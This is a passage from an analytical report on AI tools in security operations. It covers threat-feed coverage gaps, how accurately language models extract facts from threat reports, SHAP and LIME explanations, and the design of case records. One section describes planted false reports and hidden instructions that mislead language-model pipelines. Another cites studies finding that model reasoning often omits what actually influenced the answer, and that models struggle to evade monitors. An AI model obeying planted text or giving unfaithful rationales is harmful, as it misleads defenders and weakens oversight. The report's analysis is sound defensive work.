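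It is unclear how often this happens. Most indicators appear in only one feed, which suggests that wholesale copying is not the norm. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) found that 93% of the domain-address pairs and 71% of the addresses in its feeds appeared in only one feed. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a comparison in which two leading commercial vendors' indicators for 22 attackers barely overlapped. *TIBlender* (2026) collected indicators from social media and found that 97.8% were absent from one public feed and 96.7% from another.

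If most genuine indicators have only one source, as these figures suggest, a pipeline that applies the two-source rule will discard them. It will also accept indicators that one feed copied from another, because counting overlaps doesn't distinguish a copy from a second sighting.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Security vendors mostly learn about attacks from their customers' networks, so they know less about attacks on organisations that cannot afford their products. They also choose which attacks to write about. An attacker may never appear in a feed if it targets small firms in one country and its victims discuss the attacks in a language that few vendors read. The effects of sector and language are inferred from how vendors work, but other gaps in coverage can be measured.

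The usual reference for attackers' methods is ATT&CK, a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) examined 667 threat reports, mostly from established vendors, and found that 142 of the catalogue's 594 techniques appeared in none of them. Some of those techniques may be rare, but attackers could also be using them without anyone noticing or writing about it.

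The choice of source also matters. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared ATT&CK with Malpedia, another public knowledge base, and found that Malpedia covers 5.2 times as many attacker groups. The two share only 3.2% of the web addresses of the reports they cite. The difference may be partly due to ATT&CK's policy of accepting contributions only from selected organisations. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) describes earlier research that pointed out biases towards certain countries in threat intelligence and the collateral damage that blocking listed addresses can cause.

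Because of these gaps, an address's absence from every feed is weak evidence that it is harmless. A tool that treats it as strong evidence makes the same mistake as the agents in ALERT-BENCH that dismissed alerts after a search found nothing. The gaps also affect verification, because if the simulated attacks all come from published intelligence, an organisation can improve its score without becoming safer from attacks nobody has described.

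Uneven coverage also leaves models with few examples of some techniques to learn from. *CTI2TTP* (2026) assembled 150 full reports covering 125 ATT&CK techniques, 66 of which occur fewer than five times.

### How a skew sustains itself

Alevizos and Dekker warn that a biased model can reinforce its own bias. If it wrongly flags a type of traffic, analysts may look harder at similar traffic and flag more of it. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but a small calculation shows how it could persist.

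Suppose two hosting companies each send the organisation 10,000 connections a month, of which 2% are malicious. After a mistaken report about company A, the security operations centre inspects 900 of A's connections and 100 of B's. On average, it finds 18 malicious connections from A and 2 from B. If the tool then allocates each month's inspections in proportion to the malicious connections found the month before, A will keep getting 900. The data will appear to show that A is nine times as dangerous as B, even though both send the same number of malicious connections.

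Dividing by the number of inspections would correct this error, because 18 out of 900 and 2 out of 100 are both 2%. But nobody can do that division if the tool records only what it flagged, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct the error. Inspecting a random sample each month would also expose it, though analysts would have to spend time on traffic that looks harmless.

### Whether AI analysis is objective

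Alevizos and Dekker present AI as a remedy for analysts' biases. They describe algorithms as "inherently decoupled from emotions and preconceived notions", and add that models apply consistent criteria and use comprehensive data. Later, they write that a model will probably inherit any biases in its training data and that algorithms can introduce biases even when the data have none. The later section is right, and it undermines most of the earlier claim.

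Alevizos and Dekker give the example of the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, after which many organisations concentrated on ransomware and risked neglecting other threats. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, the tendency to give too much weight to what comes to mind easily. An AI model can have the same bias, because vendors publish more about an attack that is in the news, and a model that learns from their reports gets more data about it. Alevizos and Dekker say their pipeline would keep a balanced focus, but their paper later classifies training-data bias as "a form of availability bias".

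Anchoring is the bias of relying too heavily on the first piece of information. Software can do this even though it has no emotions. Elastic's triage system did so when it adopted reporters' own descriptions of how serious a flaw was.

The claim about consistency is better supported. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) gave three language models the same inputs ten times, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The ranges for precision and recall were at most 0.02 wide when the models extracted facts from reports, and up to 0.06 wide when they had to supply facts from memory. These differences are small, but a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, and a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

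Alevizos and Dekker concede in the same passage that people and AI should correct each other's biases. This is easier to defend than a claim of objectivity, but mutual correction works only if people and models make different mistakes. If both rely on the same feeds, they will share any errors in those feeds.

### How accurately language models read reports

Much threat intelligence arrives as prose, and a pipeline has to turn it into structured data. Mezzi and colleagues tested this on 350 reports about known hacking groups, with an average length of 3,009 words. Earlier studies had reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but on passages of only 18 to 106 words. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024. Their results without any examples or extra training were:

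| Item to extract | Precision | Recall | Calibration error (GPT-4o only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.16 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.25 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.28 |
| Attack method | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.13 |

Roughly three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of the right ones. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but correct only 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

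Giving the models examples improved their results for vulnerabilities but worsened them for hacking groups. Further training on other reports raised Gemini's precision on attack methods from 0.68 to 0.89 but lowered GPT-4o's precision on hacking groups from 0.87 to 0.68.

Mezzi and colleagues also tested some of the background knowledge used in attribution, the work of deciding who carried out an attack. They gave the models a group's name and description and asked for its country of origin. The models found between 70% and 78% of the correct countries. An organisation that used such answers to decide whether its attacker was a state or a criminal gang would often prepare for the wrong one.

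In the October 2026 preprint *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian repeated the extraction test on largely the same reports with three newer models: the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. On the 93 test reports, the models found 86–90% of the vulnerabilities in the answer key, but their precision was only 0.06 to 0.07.

Qian counted every vulnerability a model extracted, but the answer key contained only the main ones, at most two per report. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1. Some of the extra vulnerabilities were relevant to the attack, so the result does not mean that models have become ten times worse since 2024.

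The models invented almost nothing, with only 1.2% of the false positives having no support in the text. Qian attributes 65.6% to background mentions, where the report names the item in connection with some other attack. Another 19.9% were relevant items missing from the answer key. The breakdown also includes correct answers, so background mentions probably make up closer to three-quarters of the errors. Other language models did the labelling, and Qian had not yet checked a sample with human experts.

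Suppose a report about one group mentions, for comparison, a vulnerability that another group exploited in the past. The pipeline might record that vulnerability as part of the new attack, leading engineers to patch the wrong software first. Checking that each item appears in the report would not catch this type of error, because the vulnerability does appear there.

The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether their answers were correct. It averaged at least 80%, but only 5–32% of the answers were correct under the strict scoring, and the calibration error for vulnerabilities was 0.84 to 0.94. A better indicator, tested on the two cheaper models, was how often an item recurred when the model was asked five times, which had an error of 0.16 to 0.21.

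Qian also simulated human review guided by a ranking of how often items recurred. The top 20% of vulnerabilities contained 96% of the correct ones, but 11 of the first 13 hacking groups were wrong. A reviewer could use the ranking to save time on vulnerabilities but would have to check even the highest-ranked groups.

Recognising attackers' techniques appears to be harder still, because reports describe them in many different words. Ryan, Noor and Erfan (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, tested seven open models on sentences covering 114 techniques. The best F1 score was 0.22. Disagreement among the human annotators explains only part of this low score. Their kappa was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

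Results are better when the evidence is a log. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three language models on records of what malware did when run in isolation. The models identified malicious indicators and techniques with far fewer false positives than fixed rules did. One likely reason for the better results with logs is that each log describes a single program, whereas a report often discusses several attacks.

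Microsoft has built a workflow that extracts techniques from reports and compares them with an organisation's existing detection rules. It says the extraction results were comparable to those of experts, but its description gives no figures. Microsoft warns that language models can be inconsistent between runs and recommends human review of the final list of techniques. It also cautions that a rule matched to a technique may not detect it, because the workflow mainly compares text. Only a test on real data can show whether the rule works.

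### Planted reports and hidden instructions

The errors described so far can be accidental, but attackers can also introduce errors deliberately. They know that defenders read public reports and social media, and anyone can contribute to some of these sources. An attacker could publish a fabricated report to get a competitor's address blocked or to draw attention away from a real attack. Attackers can also plant traces that point to another group, and *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes detecting such false flags among the tasks that attribution requires.

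Qian used 45 cases to measure how much a single false sentence can change the output of the two cheaper models. When the sentence linked an invented vulnerability to the attack, the models recorded that vulnerability in 95.6% and 100% of cases. When it attributed the attack to the wrong organisation, they accepted the attribution in 73.3% and 95.6% of cases. When it retracted the true vulnerability, they dropped that vulnerability from 34.1% and 76.2% of the outputs.

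A model that extracts what a report states has done its job even when the report is false, so these numbers are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. They do show that extraction doesn't check whether the report is true. The models failed more clearly when the sentence mentioned an invented vulnerability and stated that it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%.

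Qian tested several defences, including the models' stated confidence, the recurrence of answers and a separate request to check each item. None reliably exposed the false sentences. The separate check did help GLM-5.3-Flash with ordinary background mentions, where the model marked 87.1% of the correct items as relevant, compared with 50.1% of the wrong ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the wrong ones as relevant, so the check barely distinguished between them.

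Another approach is to compare a report with other knowledge. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed checking new claims against the reputation of their sources. In *KGV*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with a graph of known facts to assess credibility, and reported a 5.7% improvement in F1 over earlier methods on their own test set. Such checks are likely to work best on claims about familiar threats, because a true report of a new attack, like a fabricated one, may have no support elsewhere.

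A second danger is poisoned training data, false examples that change what a model learns. Alevizos and Dekker want their models to update with each new piece of data, so a planted report could affect later verdicts as well as the first one. They recommend defensive distillation, a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small distortions in its input, and say it would keep the collected data cleaner. But distillation changes the model, not the data, so it would not remove a false report. Their other suggestions, such as filtering inputs, using several models and having testers attack the system, are more relevant, though the paper tests none of them.

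Language models add a third problem, because they may follow instructions hidden in the text they read. Alevizos and Dekker do not discuss this. Mezzi and colleagues excluded hidden instructions and poisoning, and Qian tested only false statements, so neither study measured how often hidden instructions succeed.

An organisation can limit the damage from errors by restricting what the tool may do. Adobe's *Building an agentic AI-powered threat intelligence platform* describes a working system in which language models extract indicators from reports and start searches of the company's logs without manual review. Analysts then receive any matches. An indicator planted in a report would waste computing power and some of the analysts' time, but the workflow does not block anything by itself. Adobe recommends running such a system alongside existing processes at first. Its account includes no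 error rates.

### The safeguards in the blueprint

Alevizos and Dekker propose protecting against bias with diverse training data, regular audits, continuous performance measurement and periodic retraining. They also suggest blind tests, in which neither the testers nor the system has information that could influence the result. They do not specify what an audit should measure, who should carry it out, or what result should lead an organisation to stop using the tool.

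Those details determine whether the proposals would work. Diverse sources would help fill gaps in coverage but could worsen false corroboration, since more feeds could copy the same entry. Retraining a model on its own past flags would preserve the loop between the two hosting companies. An audit could detect these problems by tracing a sample of entries to their origin and comparing error rates by region, but auditors told only to look for bias might not do either.

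The paper's proposal for rollback is more concrete. The system should save a checkpoint before any playbook action, so that staff can restore the earlier state if the action proves wrong or harmful. The paper does not specify how anyone would discover the mistake or who would decide to reverse it. In the example of the blocked supplier, a checkpoint would restore the firewall but not the lost orders. The address would also still be in three feeds, so the pipeline might block it again at the next update.

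Alevizos and Dekker say that experts should authorise high-risk actions, but they do not define high risk, and they describe automatic firewall changes with no approval step. They leave the choice of which "runbacks" (presumably runbooks, another name for playbooks) to automate for future research, so their blueprint does not settle when the system may act alone.

For transparency, they recommend models that people can interpret, visualisations, and the techniques SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. They also ask for detailed logs, documentation of algorithms and training data, and regular communication about the tool's limits. They do not list what the system should record about each verdict, such as where each source got its information. In the supplier example, SHAP might correctly show that the number of sources had raised the score, but the analyst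 would still not know that two of the three sources were copies.

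## Why the reasons for a verdict are hard to inspect

The agent that wrongly escalated the mail login explained its verdict in clear English, but its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. A classifier would have given only a score, though researchers have methods for probing such scores. The agent is therefore not necessarily easier to check, even if an analyst might reasonably think so. Three things make verdicts hard to inspect, and better documentation helps with only some of them.

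### Secrecy, unreadable computation and length

Some vendors keep their methods secret. Ndichu and colleagues note that certain commercial products use triage results to adjust detection, but that the logic of these adjustments is proprietary. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. One wanted to be able to redact explanations before customers saw them, for the same reason that a company doesn't show customers its source code.

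Other tools are opaque even to the people who built them. A neural network turns an alert's features into a score using thousands or millions of learned numbers, and no single number corresponds to a reason such as "this user is travelling". A vendor could therefore publish all the numbers without making the verdict any clearer.

An agent's investigation is readable but very long. AIDA processed about 37,000 tokens per alert in its ablation test. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading. Some of the text is repeated, but no analyst could read much of it for every alert.

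Documentation can reveal a secret method if the vendor is willing to write it down. It can also make a long investigation practical to review, since a list of the searches and their results might fit on a page. It cannot make a neural network's computation readable, and can at most record how engineers trained the model and how well it performed in tests.

A method may be hard to follow even when it is fully written out. Mink's participants did not consistently find rule-based tools easier to interpret than machine learning, especially when the rules were complex or someone else had written them.

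### How SHAP and LIME explain a score

SHAP and LIME, the best-known feature-attribution methods, both feed the model altered copies of the alert and record how the score changes.

An invented classifier, simple enough to check by hand, scores login alerts from 0 to 1 and escalates any that reach 0.5. Every alert starts at 0.1. The classifier adds 0.6 if the detection rule rarely fires or the login came from a new address, with nothing extra if both are true. It adds 0.2 if the login was outside working hours. An alert with all three traits scores 0.9.

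SHAP starts from a reference alert, here one with none of the traits. It adds the traits one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each:

contribution of trait i = average over all orders of [score(S and i) − score(S)]

S stands for the traits already added. The rare rule adds 0.6 when it comes before the new address and nothing when it comes after, so its average contribution is 0.3. The three contributions always add up to the difference between the alert's score and the reference score, which is 0.8 here.

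LIME makes altered copies of the alert, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear formula to their scores. The resulting explanation depends on how quickly the weight decreases as the copies become less similar.

| Trait | SHAP | LIME, all copies weighted equally | LIME, nearly all weight on copies with one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
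| New address | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outside working hours | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the narrow weighting, LIME ranks the time of day first and gives the other two traits no credit, because removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.9. SHAP ranks the time of day last. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP shows what raised the score above the reference alert's, while the narrow version of LIME shows which single change would lower it. If an analyst learns that the new address belongs to an employee's hotel, SHAP's ranking suggests that the score should fall, but the score would stay at 0.9.

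SHAP and LIME describe associations inside a model, but cannot by themselves establish that those associations are causal or correct (*Beyond Detection Accuracy*, 2026). Neither method shows whether a login was an attack or whether the classifier's formula makes sense.

### Disagreement on real models

SHAP and LIME disagree on real detectors too. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) applied both to the same neural network and compared how they ranked its features. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.137, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

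Altered copies can describe traffic that could not exist, such as a connection that has a TCP-only setting but doesn't use TCP, or one whose average packet size is larger than its maximum. Training does not prepare the model for such inputs, but its responses to them still affect the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a method only queries valid traffic, two models that behave identically on valid traffic will get the same explanation. Without that restriction, the explanations can differ.

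They then built a version of LIME that samples more realistic values and repairs copies that break the rules. In six of their twelve comparisons, ordinary LIME had chosen the same top features on every run. With the new version, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. The apparent stability had depended on how LIME made its copies, though the experiment doesn't show whether the new sampling or the repairs caused the drop.

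*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar differences on real alerts. The researchers trained a neural network on alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology, and it classified over 99% of its test alerts correctly. They explained its verdicts with LIME, SHAP and two methods designed for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. For one alert that the network rated important, SHAP highlighted the internal and external port numbers, while LIME highlighted how often the detection rule fired and a clustering program's rating of how unusual the alert was.

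The researchers measured faithfulness by replacing features and checking whether the score changed as much as the explanation implied. They also asked the SOC's analysts to name the five most important features and counted how many appeared in each method's top five.

| Method | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Share of the analysts' five features found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 53% |
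| SHAP | 0.40 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 34% |

DeepLIFT was clearly the best on this network. Overlap with the analysts' features shows that an explanation resembles what an expert would say, but Kalakoti and colleagues also treat it as evidence that the explanations are valid, which doesn't follow. If the network had relied on an accidental pattern in the data, a correct explanation would have included that pattern and scored lower as a result.

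A stricter approach is to prove which features are enough to determine the verdict, whatever values the others take. For the invented login alert, the rare rule alone would be enough, since it guarantees a score of at least 0.7. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared proofs of this kind with SHAP and LIME rankings on a network-intrusion dataset and found average correlations of only 0.14 and 0.18. Those figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a proof sorts features into two groups, and a full ranking cannot match that exactly.

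Some evidence suggests that LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a model's decisions, agree with each other. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that they chose the same top three features for 91.4% of 500 high-risk decisions. But the same passage states that the study's SHAP software doesn't work with the model that made those decisions, so it is unclear what the researchers compared.

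More careful engineering can reduce the disagreement but probably not eliminate it. When two features carry much the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that no ranking of the features can then be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that a family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models even though raising that feature increases one model's score and lowers the other's.

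People who use explanation methods have no settled way to deal with conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate study, they showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Neither study was specific to security, but an analyst with two minutes per alert is unlikely to handle such conflicts better.

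### Shortcut learning

Explanations have been more useful for finding faults in a model before anyone deploys it. Researchers mainly use them to find shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by relying on an incidental feature of its dataset. For example, if researchers record normal traffic on Monday and launch all their attacks from one laptop on Tuesday, a model can separate the two almost perfectly by using the laptop's address or the date, without learning anything about attacks.

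The usual test will not reveal this, because researchers often split a dataset at random into training and test parts, so the laptop and the date appear in both. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes both shortcuts in datasets of traffic from connected devices, along with a third, in which connections from one recording session end up in both parts.

Two studies made the problem widely known. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), by Arp and colleagues, identified ten pitfalls in security research, including false correlations, unrepresentative data and inaccurate labels, and found that they were widespread and could make systems look better than they were. *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022), by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, introduced Trustee, software that helps engineers look for such faults. It takes a trained model and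 its training data and builds a decision tree that closely imitates the model. An engineer can read the tree and notice if, for example, its first question is about something irrelevant. Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee on published models and found shortcuts, false correlations and poor handling of data unlike the training set.

Later work has found similar shortcuts in datasets that researchers still use. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) identified several in CIC-IDS2017, a standard intrusion dataset, and found that models trained on such data often did well on it but poorly on other data. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that identifiers in a popular dataset of encrypted traffic may reveal the category that a model is supposed to infer.

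Removing a known shortcut may leave a model relying on another. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) tested whether models for industrial networks failed on unfamiliar networks because they had memorised port numbers. The researchers replaced the exact numbers with broad ranges, and the models still failed. SHAP showed that a decision tree now relied most on one of the ranges. That range was 96 times as common in attacks on the training network as in one of the two other datasets, and 435 times as common as in the other.

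SHAP helped here because the researchers could compare networks. An analyst looking at a single alert would have seen a port range at the top of the explanation and probably found it sensible, since attackers do target particular ports. Engineers are therefore better placed than analysts to catch shortcuts, but they need data from a second network to do it.

### Whether a written rationale is the real reason

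Language models explain their verdicts in prose, but the explanation may not give the actual reason for the verdict. The agent in the mail case wrote that seven logins in three minutes looked like a script. An analyst could evaluate that reason, but the model might have proposed escalation for another, such as a phrase in the alert's title, and written the sentence about scripts because security reports contain similar sentences.

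Researchers call a stated rationale faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. A rationale can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, and even then everything else the model has processed can influence the verdict too.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so a more detailed rationale is not necessarily a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. In triage, the SIEM's severity rating or an earlier analyst's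 comment might act as a hint.

The result may be less worrying for difficult investigations. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it can't solve some hard problems without working through the steps in text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had trouble hiding what they were doing on such problems. An agent that has to connect evidence from several searches therefore probably reveals more in its reasoning than one that labels an alert immediately. But neither experiment used security alerts, and both used models that are now old.

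Shortening a model's rationale makes it even harder to tell whether the text reflects how the model reached its verdict. Zhao and colleagues trained their triage models to write three to five bullet points before each verdict, and describe the result as auditable. To create the training examples, one language model wrote an explanation of 10 to 15 steps for each alert, and software kept the steps that most affected the probability of the correct label. The bullets are easier to read than the full explanation, but the software measured each step's effect on a base model rather than on the models the SOC would use. The selection therefore doesn't show whether the bullets determine the deployed model's verdicts.

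An organisation can test whether a stated reason affected the verdict by changing the evidence. In the mail case, engineers could remove six of the seven logins from the records and rerun the agent several times. If it still escalated the alert, the number of logins was not essential to the verdict, even if the rationale cited it. These tests take too long to run on every alert, but a SOC could run them on a sample.

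The list of searches is more trustworthy than the rationale, because ordinary software runs the searches and can record them. If an agent states that it found no suspicious activity on a server, a reviewer can check the log to see whether it searched that server's records. ALERT-BENCH used such logs to find that agents tended to dismiss alerts after searches that returned nothing.

### What analysts want explained

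Most of Mink's 18 participants liked the idea of explanations. The interviewers described four kinds to them. Sixteen thought seeing similar past examples would help, and 16 thought the same about seeing the suspicious history of the file or address. Fifteen liked highlighted features, and 14 liked a confidence score. These are mostly opinions about hypothetical tools, since only three participants had used a tool that highlighted features and seven had seen confidence scores.

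Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Participants mentioned confidence scores only as a way to check the model. SHAP and LIME also mainly help people do that. An analyst handling an incident is more likely to ask who the attacker is, what else they have touched, and whether the SOC has seen this before.

Participants also worried about bad explanations. One feared that a convincing but wrong explanation would lead an analyst to close a real attack as a false positive. Another thought general explanations were fairly safe but suggested actions were risky, because following a wrong one could make the situation worse.

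*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested several explanation formats with 24 participants. Participants found confidence scores alone "helpful but insufficient", and some hesitated to trust prose even though it was quick to read. They praised counterfactuals, which describe how an alert would have to differ for the verdict to change. For the invented login alert, a counterfactual might be that the classifier would have dismissed it if the rule had been common and the address familiar. This mentions both traits together, so it covers the case that the rankings handled poorly. Participants also liked a layered format that let them ask for more detail.

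Ndichu and colleagues likewise consider counterfactuals well suited to SOCs, because they suggest what to investigate next. They say explanation methods have been adopted slowly because they integrate poorly with analysts' tools, add delay, and use formats that do not correspond to security concepts. The delay need not be a serious obstacle, since El-Mahmoud's modified LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation. At that rate, a single machine could explain all of NCSA's 13,764 daily alerts in about six and a half hours. Format is harder to fix, because although language models can turn feature scores into readable sentences, the analyst then has to trust a second model to describe the first one correctly.

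All of these findings concern what people say they want. Whether explanations improve their decisions is a matter for experiments on human review.

### Reliability without reasons

Some practitioners would give up explanations for a tool that makes fewer mistakes. Most of Mink's participants still named poor effectiveness as a key barrier to adopting machine learning, and complained mainly about false positives. Researchers tend to assume that the barrier is the lack of explanation. People depend on plenty of technology they can't explain, and a tool that is right 99.9% of the time for unknown reasons is more useful than one that is often wrong but comes with explanations.

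This argument is strong where a SOC can measure reliability. NCSA's automatic blocking handles many similar alerts, so staff can check a sample and count the errors, and they can reverse a wrong block. Explaining each block would add little.

Evidence of a tool's reliability is much weaker for serious intrusions, because few organisations have enough of them to measure it. The true alerts at NCSA came from only three attacks. Even if a tool had caught all three, its true recall could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Staged attacks would provide more cases, but a model can score well on them through shortcuts. A high score is good evidence of reliability only if the test data come from a different network or a later period than the training data, and even then only for the kinds of attack in the test.

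To check the verdict on a single alert with serious consequences, an analyst mainly needs the evidence. An average score or an account of the model's reasoning can't settle whether that verdict is right, and one of Mink's participants didn't know anyone who acts on an alert without investigating it first. In the mail case, an analyst who saw the login records and a list of what the agent had not searched could have correctly dismissed the alert without knowing why the model recommended escalating it.

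## What a tool should record about its method, biases and missing data

A SOC needs both a case record, which is what the tool writes down about a single verdict, and tool documentation, which is the standing description of the tool's method, test results, known biases and limits. It needs both because the evidence an analyst uses to check one verdict does not show how often the tool gets such alerts wrong.

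### Two documents

Zhao and colleagues tested their triage models on alerts with information removed. When three or more critical fields were missing, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. The tool documentation should include this result, but an analyst can use it only if the case record lists the fields missing from the alert under review.

A bias only shows up across many cases, so a single case record can't reveal it. If a tool dismisses one in five attacks on Linux servers, each dismissal may look reasonable by itself.

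The two documents cover the same subjects at different levels:

| Subject | Tool documentation | Case record |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, its instructions and thresholds, and the date of every change | The exact version that handled this alert |
| Data sources | The logs and feeds the tool can search, and those it cannot | Each search, with its time range and results |
| Evidence | What the tool requires before it dismisses or escalates | The records for and against an attack |
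| Alternatives | The explanations it should always consider | The explanations it considered here, and why it rejected any |
| Confidence | How often past verdicts were right at each level of confidence | The probability that this alert is an attack |
| Biases | Error rates by type of system, user and attack | Any known bias that applies to this alert |
| Missing data | Sources the organisation does not collect | Sources that were offline or that the tool did not search |
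| Grounds for change | Results that would lead the SOC to retest or withdraw the tool | Evidence that would reverse this verdict |

The recorded version has to identify the tool's instructions as well as its model. Elastic's agents came to agree with analysts far more often without a change of model, so a test result from before that improvement would not apply to the improved tool.

### A case record with an offline log

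In this invented example, a detection rule reports that FS-07, a Linux server that stores the finance department's files, uploaded 6.2 GB to an unfamiliar address at 02:14 on a Tuesday. One of the tool's sources is the program log, which lists the programs that run on each machine. The log from FS-07 was offline that night.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Large upload to a new address, FS-07, 02:14 | Software |
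| Version | Model of 3 August, instructions version 41 | Software |
| Firewall log, past 90 days | 1 of 310,452 connections went to this address, which belongs to a cloud-storage company | Software |
| Login log, past 24 hours | 14 logins, all successful and all by the backup account | Software |
| Change calendar, this week | 0 of 31 entries mention FS-07 | Software |
| Program log, 01:00–03:00 | 0 of 0 records show an unapproved program. Nothing arrived from 23:40 to 06:05, and the usual rate is 400 records an hour. Status: not collected | Software |
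| Evidence of an attack | New address, sensitive files, no planned change | Model |
| Evidence of harmless activity | Backups normally start at 02:00, and no login failed | Model |
| Alternatives | A new backup provider missing from the calendar; an employee copying files; an intruder using the backup account | Model |
| Known bias | In its last test, the tool missed 16 of 80 attacks on Linux servers | Software, from the tool documentation |
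| Verdict | Unresolved, so escalate. Probability of an attack: 5% | Model |
| What would change it | The copy of the program log on the server's own disk, or confirmation from the backup team | Model |

The most important entry is "0 of 0", which means the search found no matches and there were no records to search. A working program log would have held about 800 records for those two hours, and if a search for unapproved programs had still found nothing, the correct entry would have been "0 of 800". The SIEM returns the same result in both cases, a successful search with no matches. To tell them apart, the software also has to count all the records that the source holds for that machine and period. This count doesn't work for a log that often records nothing for hours, so such a source should send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running.

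Two existing designs, ALERT-BENCH's logs and AIDA's append-only ledger, separate searches that failed from searches that found nothing. But both would have counted a search of an offline log as an ordinary empty search, because it ran without an error.

The difference between "no records found" and "records not collected" can reverse a verdict. Suppose that 1 in 20 alerts with this evidence turns out to be an attack, before anyone looks at the program log. The log, when it works, shows an unapproved program in 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless uploads. The SOC dismisses an alert if the probability of an attack is below 1%. The odds start at 1 to 19, and Bayes' theorem multiplies them by how much likelier the search result is in an attack than in a harmless upload:

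| Program log | Multiply the odds by | Probability of an attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 800 records match | 10% ÷ 95% = 0.105 | 0.55% | Dismiss |
| At least 1 of 800 matches | 90% ÷ 5% = 18 | 49% | Escalate |
| 0 of 0 records | 1 | 5% | Escalate |

An offline log returns nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the probability of an attack stays at 5%. A tool that treated the result as "0 of 800" would calculate 0.55% and close the alert.

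The outage may be evidence of an attack, because intruders sometimes switch off logging. If the program log is offline on 1% of harmless nights but during 10% of attacks, the outage multiplies the odds of an attack by 10 and raises the probability to 34%. But if forty servers lost their logs during a planned update, the outage is almost no evidence about FS-07. The software should therefore record how many machines lost their logs and, if it can, the cause.

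### When a gap matters

If a SOC escalated every alert with missing or corrupted data, its backlog would soon return. Zhao and colleagues treat rates of 5–15% for such data as typical of SOC logs. If that meant one alert in ten was affected, NCSA's nine-person team would receive about 1,376 of these alerts a day, or about 153 per person.

Most of those gaps would not change the verdict, and a tool can check this by working out the verdict for each possible result of the missing search. For FS-07, a clean program log would lead to dismissal and a suspicious one to escalation, so the gap matters. But if only 1 in 10,000 alerts of a common type were attacks, even a log showing an unapproved program would raise the probability of an attack to only 0.18%, and the SOC would dismiss the alert either way. The tool should still record that gap but need not escalate the alert because of it.

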